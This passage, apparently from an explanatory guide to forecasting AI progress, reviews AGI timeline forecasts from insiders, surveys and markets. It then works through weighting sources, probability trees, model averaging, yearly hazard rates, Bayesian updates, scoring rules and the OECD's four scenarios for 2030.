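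The site's main AGI question requires a single system to pass four tests. It has to convince expert judges that it is human in a two-hour adversarial Turing test, and assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. It also has to average 90% on MMLU, a broad exam, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming interview problems at the first attempt. By 2025 the best models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU. The forecast date isn't an estimate of when AI will automate research, because an AI that could run a research laboratory would still fail if it couldn't build the car.

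Small details matter just as much in betting markets. In one play-money market on the *AI 2027* scenario, people bet on whether the leading AI company's revenue will exceed $45 billion over the whole of calendar year 2026. Most forecasts use annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue times 12. If revenue triples steadily over a year, the calendar-year total is about 60% of December's annualised figure.

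Real-money prices have a further problem over long periods. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2040 costs 50 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% expects to earn about 2.4% a year for 14 years, which is less than many savings accounts pay. Nobody has much reason to correct that price, so markets are more useful for questions about next year.

### Insiders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or sooner, and in October he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about some of the earlier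 figures.

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. This is much harder than the exam questions in the Metaculus criteria, but it doesn't require the system to assemble a model car, as Metaculus does.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. In November 2026 he thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2028. His date has also hardly moved, since in 2011 he already gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

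Anthropic is unusual in having had an official forecast. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*). With weeks to go, AI arguably meets that standard in mathematics but doesn't seem to in most disciplines. METR found in October that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to AI training on its own.

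### What happened to forecasts that have come due

A forecaster's percentage of correct predictions means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69, but those totals alone don't show whether the record is good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) argues that the only fair test is to compare forecasters with one another on the same questions.

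Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes close to this, with 421 people answering the same questions about the end of 2025. Many came through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Those who expected it earlier predicted 2025 about as accurately as the rest. The table below also includes forecasts from the 2024 survey of AI researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and *AI 2027*. The scenario's writers graded their own 2025 predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

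| Who forecast it | What they forecast | Median or stated forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421 forecasters | Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 421 forecasters | Hacking exercises (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 421 forecasters | Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 421 forecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
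| 421 forecasters | Americans who call technology the top national problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slightly slow |
| Expert panel | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Too slow |
| AI researchers | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 | Far too slow |

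The worst misses were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the expert panel's first report, reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI solved one ten months later. Even Benjamin Todd, who expected fast progress, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

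Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, blames part of this kind of error on expecting a pace between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it. AI stayed on the faster trend. Todd also misread test scores. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can hide a lot of progress. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

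Company leaders mostly erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. In 2025 Elon Musk predicted chatbots smarter than humans by the end of the year, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Amodei replied that his prediction had come true at Anthropic and that people were reading too much into it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), still judged it clearly wrong. Todd's rule of thumb is that advances these leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

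*AI 2027* shows how much a forecast's grade can depend on the grading method. Its writers put the pace of events in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's. Averaging all the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but almost half of those predictions concerned compute. By the autumn of 2026 Todd was citing 70 to 90%. But a central version of the scenario's model has the 80% time horizon reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October Todd thought it was on track for about six hours, a twentieth of that. A forecast that progress will speed up every year can look nearly right in its first year and be far off in its second.

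### Two forecasters who changed their minds

Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. Cotra forecast revenue of $17 billion, but the annualised figure in December was $30.5 billion. Total revenue during 2025 was close to $17 billion, so the same forecast would have been accurate if it had been scored against the year's total.

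In January 2026, Cotra forecast that AI agents would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra corrected this within weeks, raising the guess to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

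Yet METR's November figure for the best public models was up to 27 hours, close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, and the old ones might have given a much higher number. The January forecast may have been too slow or nearly right, and the correction may have gone too far. In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, and kept that estimate after the update. It hasn't happened, which is consistent with a 10% forecast.

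Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was quite plausible, perhaps with a 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected the time horizon to double every 170 days or so for the next two years.

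METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, so Greenblatt's forecast was too slow. A reader had reasonably asked at the time whether Greenblatt was making too much of one model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. The forecast is still useful because its reasons were written down. Readers can see that it relied on pretraining giving weak returns, and can drop it now that pretraining has recovered.

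All of these results come from the same two years, when progress sped up, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress would look skilled. Twenty scored questions about 2025 and 2026 therefore provide much less evidence than twenty independent tests would, and they are little help in judging who will be right if AI progress slows down.

### Inside knowledge, motives and copying

Dwarkesh Patel described a conversation with an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. According to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026), the employee had inside information but couldn't share it. The forecast deserves some weight because company staff see unreleased models months before anyone else. But outsiders can't check whether the information was a remarkable result or an impressive demonstration.

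Insiders also have interests that can push their forecasts earlier or later. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and a forecast of rapid progress attracts investors and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. But a company that wants to avoid regulation has reason to play down its progress, and METR found that Anthropic's public report in August understated how much its research had sped up.

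Self-selection may bias forecasts from AI company employees more than dishonesty does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and they then work alongside others who agree. Academics have less reason to exaggerate, but many haven't seen the best systems in use.

Forecasters also influence one another. After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within days. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complained that many of them were belatedly accounting for an acceleration the companies had already been describing. If five people revise their forecasts because of one report, their revisions are one piece of evidence, and a forecaster who has already used the report has already counted that evidence.

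The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates back and forth. During 2025 their dates drifted later, towards those of a rival group, FutureSearch (2026), which expected research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention to slow progress. In early 2026 two of them returned to earlier dates, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made their dates slightly earlier still in the middle of the year. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can shift just because different people answered, so following the same people over time is more informative.

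Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. The agreement adds some support, but less than it seems to, because the people who answer surveys and trade in markets read the same charts that go into the models.

Experts also disagree with one another. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose writer works at OpenAI, reports that staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly doubted METR's findings, citing the redactions and Anthropic's growing spending on compute.

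### Why Patel changed position

Patel's update is worth more than most because Patel gave reasons that outsiders can check. In June 2025, Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website that it was hard to get normal, humanlike work out of language models, mainly because they don't keep learning on the job. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

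In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and would then match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel gave two main reasons. The first was evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Besides METR's report, Patel cited OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents, whose daily use rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 each in one summer. The second was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Patel argued that AI research suits these systems even better, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe works, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Much of the progress may also come from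 connecting existing ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still objects that models' weak ability to learn on the job limits their productivity, and says it is totally wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. The new argument is that this limit matters less for AI research, which doesn't need as much of that kind of learning.

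A reader can therefore accept part of the update. Someone who has already allowed for METR's report should make no further change because of it. Someone who hadn't considered the comparison with mathematics might adjust their forecast, but only a little, because testing a training method takes far more resources than checking a proof. Readers should give Patel's new date almost no weight beyond those reasons.

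### A rule for weighting sources

The forecaster should first convert every forecast into a probability of the same event by the same date, and leave out any that can't be converted. Sources deserve more weight if they are recent, give reasons, and have outperformed others on similar questions. People who rely on the same evidence, or who share an employer or a circle of friends, should together get the weight of one source. The forecaster's own independent estimate should keep the largest share of the weight, unless the forecaster has a poor record.

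Averaging dates directly is a mistake because one extreme answer can pull the average far from the others. If three people say 2029, 2033 and 2090, the average is 2051, which none of them believes. Averaging their probabilities for a fixed date avoids this.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will outperform professionals at nearly all non-physical work by the end of 2033. The expert panel gave a 20% chance by 2039, so 10% by 2033 is a fair guess. Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI, but its question had different terms. The forecasts of company leaders who expect AGI in 2028 or 2029 might translate to 80% after an allowance for delays. The forecaster's own estimate of 45% and all the weights are only illustrative.

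| Source | Chance by end of 2033 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | 45% | 0.4 | 18 points |
| Expert panel | 10% | 0.2 | 2 points |
| Metaculus | 50% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Company leaders, as one group | 80% | 0.2 | 16 points |
| Weighted average | | | 46% |

If the forecaster counted three company leaders separately and gave everyone equal weight, the answer would rise from 46% to 58% without any new evidence. Giving the panel a weight of 0.4 and the forecaster's own estimate 0.2 would instead lower it to 39%. A forecaster should publish the 39% to 58% range along with the 46%, because nobody knows the right weights.

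The weights should also change as forecasts reach their target dates. In the November debate, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it at more than 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Their forecasts for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, whereas Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. By the end of 2027, it should be much clearer which of them deserves more weight.

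## Turning the evidence into probabilities and revising them

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a probability by splitting a large question into smaller ones, estimating a probability for each, and multiplying them. The example here is how far the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, it would rise by 28. A rise of under five points counts as a stall, five to 20 as a slowdown, 20 to 40 as continued growth, and more than 40 as acceleration. Replacement means that models built on the present approach gain under five points, but a different kind of system beats the old record by at least five.

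### A probability tree for the end of 2031

The tree first splits on whether money, chips, power and data keep growing at close to their recent rates, then on whether the present approach keeps turning them into more capable AI. If it does, the next split is whether AI's help with research speeds up progress enough to change the outcome. If it doesn't, the next split is whether another approach replaces it in time. All percentages in this example are illustrative.

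| Inputs | Present approach | Next step | Outcome | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing (60%) | Keeps working (80%) | Feedback adds speed (50%) | Acceleration | 24% |
| Keep growing (60%) | Keeps working (80%) | Feedback adds little (50%) | Continued growth | 24% |
| Keep growing (60%) | Stalls (20%) | Replacement in time (40%) | Replacement | 4.8% |
| Keep growing (60%) | Stalls (20%) | No replacement (60%) | Stall | 7.2% |
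| Slow down (40%) | Keeps working (55%) | Feedback makes up the loss (25%) | Continued growth | 5.5% |
| Slow down (40%) | Keeps working (55%) | Feedback doesn't (75%) | Slowdown | 16.5% |
| Slow down (40%) | Stalls (45%) | Replacement in time (15%) | Replacement | 2.7% |
| Slow down (40%) | Stalls (45%) | No replacement (85%) | Stall | 15.3% |

The chance that the present approach stalls is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%, or 30%. A replacement arrives in time in a quarter of those cases, so the chance of an overall stall is

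30% × (1 − 25%) = 22.5%

Someone who gives current methods a 30% chance of hitting a wall, and reports that as the chance that AI stalls, overstates the risk of a stall by a third, because that risk is 22.5%. The other totals are 24% for acceleration, 29.5% for continued growth, 16.5% for slowdown and 7.5% for replacement.

The 30% chance of a stall is on the high side. History alone suggested a one-in-four chance of any slowdown, and a stall is less likely than a slowdown of any size. A forecaster would need further reasons to go as high as 30%, such as limits on chips and power around 2030.

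### Which numbers matter most

To find out which estimates deserve the most work, the forecaster can change one at a time and see how far the answer moves.

| Illustrative estimate | Range tried | Chance of an overall stall |
|---|---|---|
| Present approach stalls (30%) | 10% to 50% | 7.5% to 37.5% |
| Replacement in time, if it stalls (25%) | 10% to 50% | 27% to 15% |
| Inputs keep growing (60%) | 40% to 80% | 28% to 17% |
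| Feedback adds speed, if inputs grow (50%) | 20% to 80% | 22.5% throughout |

The chance of an overall stall rises by 0.75 percentage points for each point added to the chance that the present approach stalls, but falls by only 0.3 for each point added to the chance of a replacement, because a replacement matters here only if the present approach has stalled. Someone with a week to improve this forecast should therefore spend most of it on the limits of today's methods. The last row matters far more for a question about acceleration, since the same range moves the chance of acceleration from about 10% to 38%.

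The last row is also partly an artefact of how the tree is drawn. AI that speeds up research could prevent a stall as well as speed up growth. If it halved both stall percentages, the chance of an overall stall would drop to about 11%.

The branches also depend on one another, so the tree puts the chance of a stall at 20% if inputs keep growing and 45% if they don't. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress adjusts to slower compute growth with a half-life of only months, so a shortage in 2029 would affect ability well before the end of 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, argues that a stall would also limit inputs, because revenue would stop growing and companies would find it much harder to keep raising investment.

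The chance of a replacement depends on what caused the stall. A technical limit would free up money and chips for other approaches, but a funding collapse would hurt them too. The tree uses 40% for a technical limit and 15% for a funding collapse, which gives a weighted average of 25%.

These links make the forecast more useful as 2031 gets closer. The chance of an overall stall falls to 12% if inputs are still growing strongly in late 2029 and rises to 38% if they have slowed. With a tree that used 30% and 25% in both branches, the estimate would have stayed at 22.5% in either case.

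### Averaging over models

A tree is only one model, and others always fit the past about as well. A forecast that uses only the best one leaves out the disagreement between models, which is often the largest source of uncertainty.

Suppose three models predict how much the index will gain from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031. The first uses 6 points a year, the rate of improvement Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. The second uses the recent rate of 14, and the third uses 20 to allow for research feedback. Their central estimates are 30, 70 and 100 points. Each has a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 10 points, again chosen for illustration.

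| Forecast | Chance of a gain under 40 points | Chance of a gain over 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle model alone | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Equal average of all three | 28% | 17% |

The tails widen because the variance of the averaged distribution is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their central estimates. Here that is 100 + 822, which gives a standard deviation of about 30 points instead of 10. This works only if the forecaster averages the whole distributions, a method called a linear opinion pool. Averaging only the three central estimates gives 67 points and doesn't show how much the models disagree.

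Complicated schemes for weighting forecasts rarely help much. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over 50 years of research, reports that simple averages keep beating weighting schemes that are better in theory. One explanation is that estimating the weights introduces errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) notes that most explanations cover only averages of single-number forecasts, although the puzzle also arises when combining whole probability distributions. The case for simple weights is probably stronger for AI than for most subjects, because Sarma and colleagues found very few resolved forecasts from which to estimate better weights.

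The AI Futures Project now predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. It extrapolates METR's time horizon, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, then averages the results using weights that each forecaster chooses. All three methods gave similar dates. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people chose the settings for all three and admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

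Even an average leaves out the possibility that all the models share a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Brendan, a forecaster with the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance of this milestone by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%, partly because of unknown factors. The formula also gives 60% for someone who thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound and would otherwise say 20%.

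Such adjustments often produce a long tail of late dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Reporting only the median would hide the gap of more than 50 years between the 50% and 90% dates.

Even if we knew every setting of a model exactly, the timing it predicts could still be uncertain. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a runaway research loop whose first doubling takes 4.5 months. If progress comes in many small ideas, the loop runs away after almost exactly 16.65 months. If progress depends on a few large ideas, the loop has a 14 to 20% chance of running away within a year, but it could also take far longer because a single missing idea can delay all progress.

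### Yearly odds after 2031

For later years it helps to estimate the chance that an advance arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. As Epoch AI explains in an account of Open Philanthropy's method, these yearly chances combine by multiplying the chances of failure:

P(by year n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

where h₁ is the chance in the first year, h₂ the chance in the second, and so on.

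The formula also works backwards, from cumulative probabilities to yearly ones. Brendan gave a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This implies a chance of about 23% a year in the three and a half years before 2030. In the 40% of cases where the milestone hasn't arrived by then, it has an even chance of arriving over the next five years, or about 13% a year. The implied yearly chance falls by almost half after 2030, even though the cumulative probability keeps rising.

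The main reason to expect such a fall is that inputs can't keep growing this fast. 80,000 Hours says ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Growth in the number of researchers would probably slow in the early 2030s as well.

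Suppose every tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to be the one that produces AI able to outperform professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The yearly chance then depends on how fast compute is growing. The table starts from an illustrative chance of 10% a year when compute grows fourfold a year.

| Period | Compute growth per year | Yearly chance if inputs slow | Yearly chance if something sustains it |
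|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 4-fold | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2032 | 2.5-fold | 6.7% | 10% |
| 2033 onwards | 1.5-fold | 3% | 10% |
| **Total by end of 2035** | | 48% | 61% |
| **Total by end of 2041** | | 57% | 79% |

The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2033 if the yearly chance stays steady, but not until 2037 if it falls. The yearly chance could also rise before it falls. If AI's growing help with research raised it from 8% in 2027 to 13% in 2030, and growth in inputs then slowed, 2030 would be the most likely year for the advance.

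AI that helps with AI research could keep the odds up by doing the work of scarce researchers and getting more from each chip. A new approach could do the same if it needed much less compute, though the survival rule gives only modest odds of one appearing in any particular year. 80,000 Hours expects at least one new source of progress by 2030, because smaller ones have appeared every year or two. Its rough forecast is a 40% chance of transformative AI in the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It says these numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

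In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should usually make its forecasts more confident. But its confidence could fall if the milestone starts to look further away, because slower growth in compute and staff lowers the yearly odds and spreads the remaining probability over more years.

### Revising the forecast after a flat year

Bayes' rule shows how far one observation should move a forecast. In its odds form it is

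odds after = odds before × P(observation | stall) / P(observation | no stall)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the best score on the index rises by less than three points during 2030. The chance of an overall stall in the tree was 22.5%, so the odds before this evidence are 22.5 to 77.5, or 0.29. If there is a two-year stall, a first-year rise this small is very likely, say 90%.

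The chance of a flat year without a lasting stall is harder to estimate. At least one such year has occurred. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best score was only 126.5 when Claude 3 Opus came out in February 2024. Progress then resumed, and within a year it was faster than before. One flat year in about three and a half would suggest a chance of about 30%, but that year came before reasoning models, so 15% seems a fair compromise.

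The likelihood ratio is then 90/15, or 6, which raises the odds to 1.74, a probability of 64%. With 30% instead of 15%, the probability would be 47%, and with 5% it would be 84%. A flat year would be strong evidence of a stall, but how strong depends on the 15% figure, which nobody knows well.

How much to revise the forecast also depends on why the year was flat. If the leading developers had agreed to a pause, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the forecast should hardly change.

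METR's time horizon and the index test many of the same models. If both stayed flat in 2030, the flat horizon would be less surprising given the flat index, so it would add less evidence. Multiplying the odds by 2 for this extra information gives 78%, whereas multiplying by 6 again would give 91%.

A forecaster can check these revisions by averaging the revised probabilities, weighted by how likely each result was. The average should equal the original 22.5% chance of a stall. That chance rises to 64% if the index is flat in 2030 and falls to about 3.3% if the index rises normally. The forecaster gave a flat year a probability of 32%, so the average is 0.32 × 64% + 0.68 × 3.3%, which matches 22.5% apart from rounding. A forecaster who can think of results that would raise the chance of a stall, but none that would lower it, has made a mistake.

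### Scoring a forecast

When a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a number. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to "yes" and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is

−ln(probability given to what happened)

and lower is again better. Both reward honesty. If the forecaster's real belief is q, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

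AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Forecast | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
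| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did badly, but the two scoring rules treat the gap between them differently. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 1.00, hardly different from the score for 2.3%. Its logarithmic score would have been 6.91, compared with 3.77 for 2.3%, and a forecast of zero would have scored infinity. The logarithmic score is better for someone who cares about surprises, though one careless zero can ruin an otherwise good record.

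The result of a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extension either. Forecasters should therefore score a simple trend on the same questions, since a good score is little evidence of skill if extending the trend would have done as well.

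Forecasts without probabilities are harder to learn from. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article predicted that AI would reach 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the test by September 2026. The forecast was plainly too slow, but because it gave no range, nobody can tell whether the writer was badly overconfident or had thought such a result quite possible.

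### Errors in combining evidence

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If an advance needs ten steps and each gets 80%, the product is 11%. But each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In that case AI progress is probably going well, so later steps should often get more than 80%. With 80% for the first step and 95% for each of the rest, the product is 50%. Some steps may also be unnecessary, because there may be another route. A good test is to write the opposite forecast as a chain too, listing everything that must go wrong to prevent the advance.

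Forecasters often give the latest release too much weight. 80,000 Hours recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Published forecasts can also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. A change that large may be justified, but recalculating the forecast without the newest model shows how much of the change depends on that model. If most of it disappears, it rests on one data point, and the forecaster should probably make only part of the change until the next release.

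Not knowing when AGI will arrive is a reason to spread the probability more widely, over earlier years as well as later ones. People who argue that "nobody knows how to build AGI, so it must be decades away" are treating ignorance as evidence for delay. Similarly, doubt about a forecasting model should move the estimate towards what the forecaster would believe without the model. If that belief lies between 2% and 70%, doubt would lower a model's 70% chance of AGI by 2030 but raise a 2% chance.

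Lifland moves dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. An earlier model predicted superhuman coding by December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030, and by late 2025 the later date looked more accurate. Large projects also tend to meet more unexpected obstacles than unexpected shortcuts. These are reasons to expect such forecasts to be too early, but other evidence can outweigh them.

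## Writing scenarios and planning when the odds are disputed

One forecaster can put the chance of a stall in AI progress by 2031 at 8%, and another with equally good reasons can put it at 40%. A ministry that has to set its budget this year can't wait for them to agree, but it can still plan by using scenarios. A scenario is a story about how the future could go, detailed enough for a planner to work out what it would mean for a law, a budget or a building.

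A percentage is still the better tool when a decision depends on a single event, as when an insurer sets a price. But it doesn't describe the world in which the event happens. Sarma and colleagues add that officials given a 20% chance learn little about whether anything they do would change it. They compare planning for AI to defence planning, where governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is.

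The UK's Government Office for Science argues in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data can't resolve the uncertainty. The claim about data is too strong for AI, because a single year of data has already made one widely used scenario much less plausible.

### Building a set

The first British set, which GO-Science built in 2023 with more than 70 experts, illustrates the method well. The team chose five drivers that were both important and very uncertain: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and geopolitics. It gave each driver two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that were inconsistent. For example, it would be inconsistent for AI to cause mass unemployment if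 hardly anyone used it. Thirteen combinations were left, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

A set of scenarios also needs observable markers, or nobody will be able to tell which scenario is coming true. The markers should be as precise as any forecasting question, such as "no model has passed 60 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2027". The most useful markers are those that differ between scenarios early, while there is still time to change the plan.

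### The OECD's four futures

The best-known AI scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In them, Hobbs and colleagues describe four ways AI could develop by 2030, based on information available up to October 2025.

- Progress stalls: the best systems are much like those of 2025. They do tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and need a lot of supervision.
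- Progress slows: AI is a useful assistant for well-defined tasks of hours or days, and people check its important decisions.
- Progress continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person about a month, with people setting the general direction.
- Progress accelerates: AI matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work, though robots mostly still lag behind.

Each scenario also has scores for nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD gave the systems of late 2024 a 2 or 3 on each. Those scores stay the same in the scenario where progress stalls. If progress accelerates, seven reach 5 and the two for physical skills reach 4.

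Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities for their four scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great. But the nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", while accepting that a wide range was possible. That amounts to a rough ranking, which readers will miss if they look only at the scenarios.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reprinted the scenarios in its chapter on capabilities by 2030, bringing them to a much larger audience. It compared the AI in the last three scenarios to useful assistants, expert collaborators and human-level remote workers. Two of the chapter's forecasts for 2030 seem to conflict: on current trends AI will do software tasks lasting several days, but in the "continues" scenario it will do tasks lasting a month. Both extend the same seven-month doubling time, but the first figure is for 80%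 success and the second for 50%. Eight doublings would take GPT-5's 80% time horizon from 26 minutes to about 111 hours, and its 50% horizon to 585 hours.

### Recomputing the curves

Each OECD scenario includes a curve for the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. All four curves start from GPT-5's 137 minutes. (One passage gives 217, apparently a misreading of METR's "2 hours and 17 minutes".) In the first scenario, the task length doubles once more and then stops growing. It keeps doubling in the other three. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last in the second scenario, a constant seven months in the third, and 10% less time than the last in the fourth.

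When the doubling time changes by a constant factor q, the number of months that n doublings take is

7 × (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1)

With q = 1.3, the total time grows without limit, so the horizon keeps rising but ever more slowly. With q = 0.9, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total never exceeds 7/0.1, or 70 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The constant curve must start in about November 2025 to reach the paper's figure of 24 days in mid-2030. If the accelerating curve starts on the same date, it becomes infinite in September 2031.

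The table's last column shows the same four rules applied to the newest measurement, 27 hours in November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Scenario | November 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2030, restarted from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours | 54 hours |
| Slows | 6.8 hours | 58 hours | 9 working months |
| Continues | 7.5 hours | 585 hours, or 3.5 working months | more than 50 working years |
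| Accelerates | 7.9 hours | 45 working years | infinite since late 2029 |

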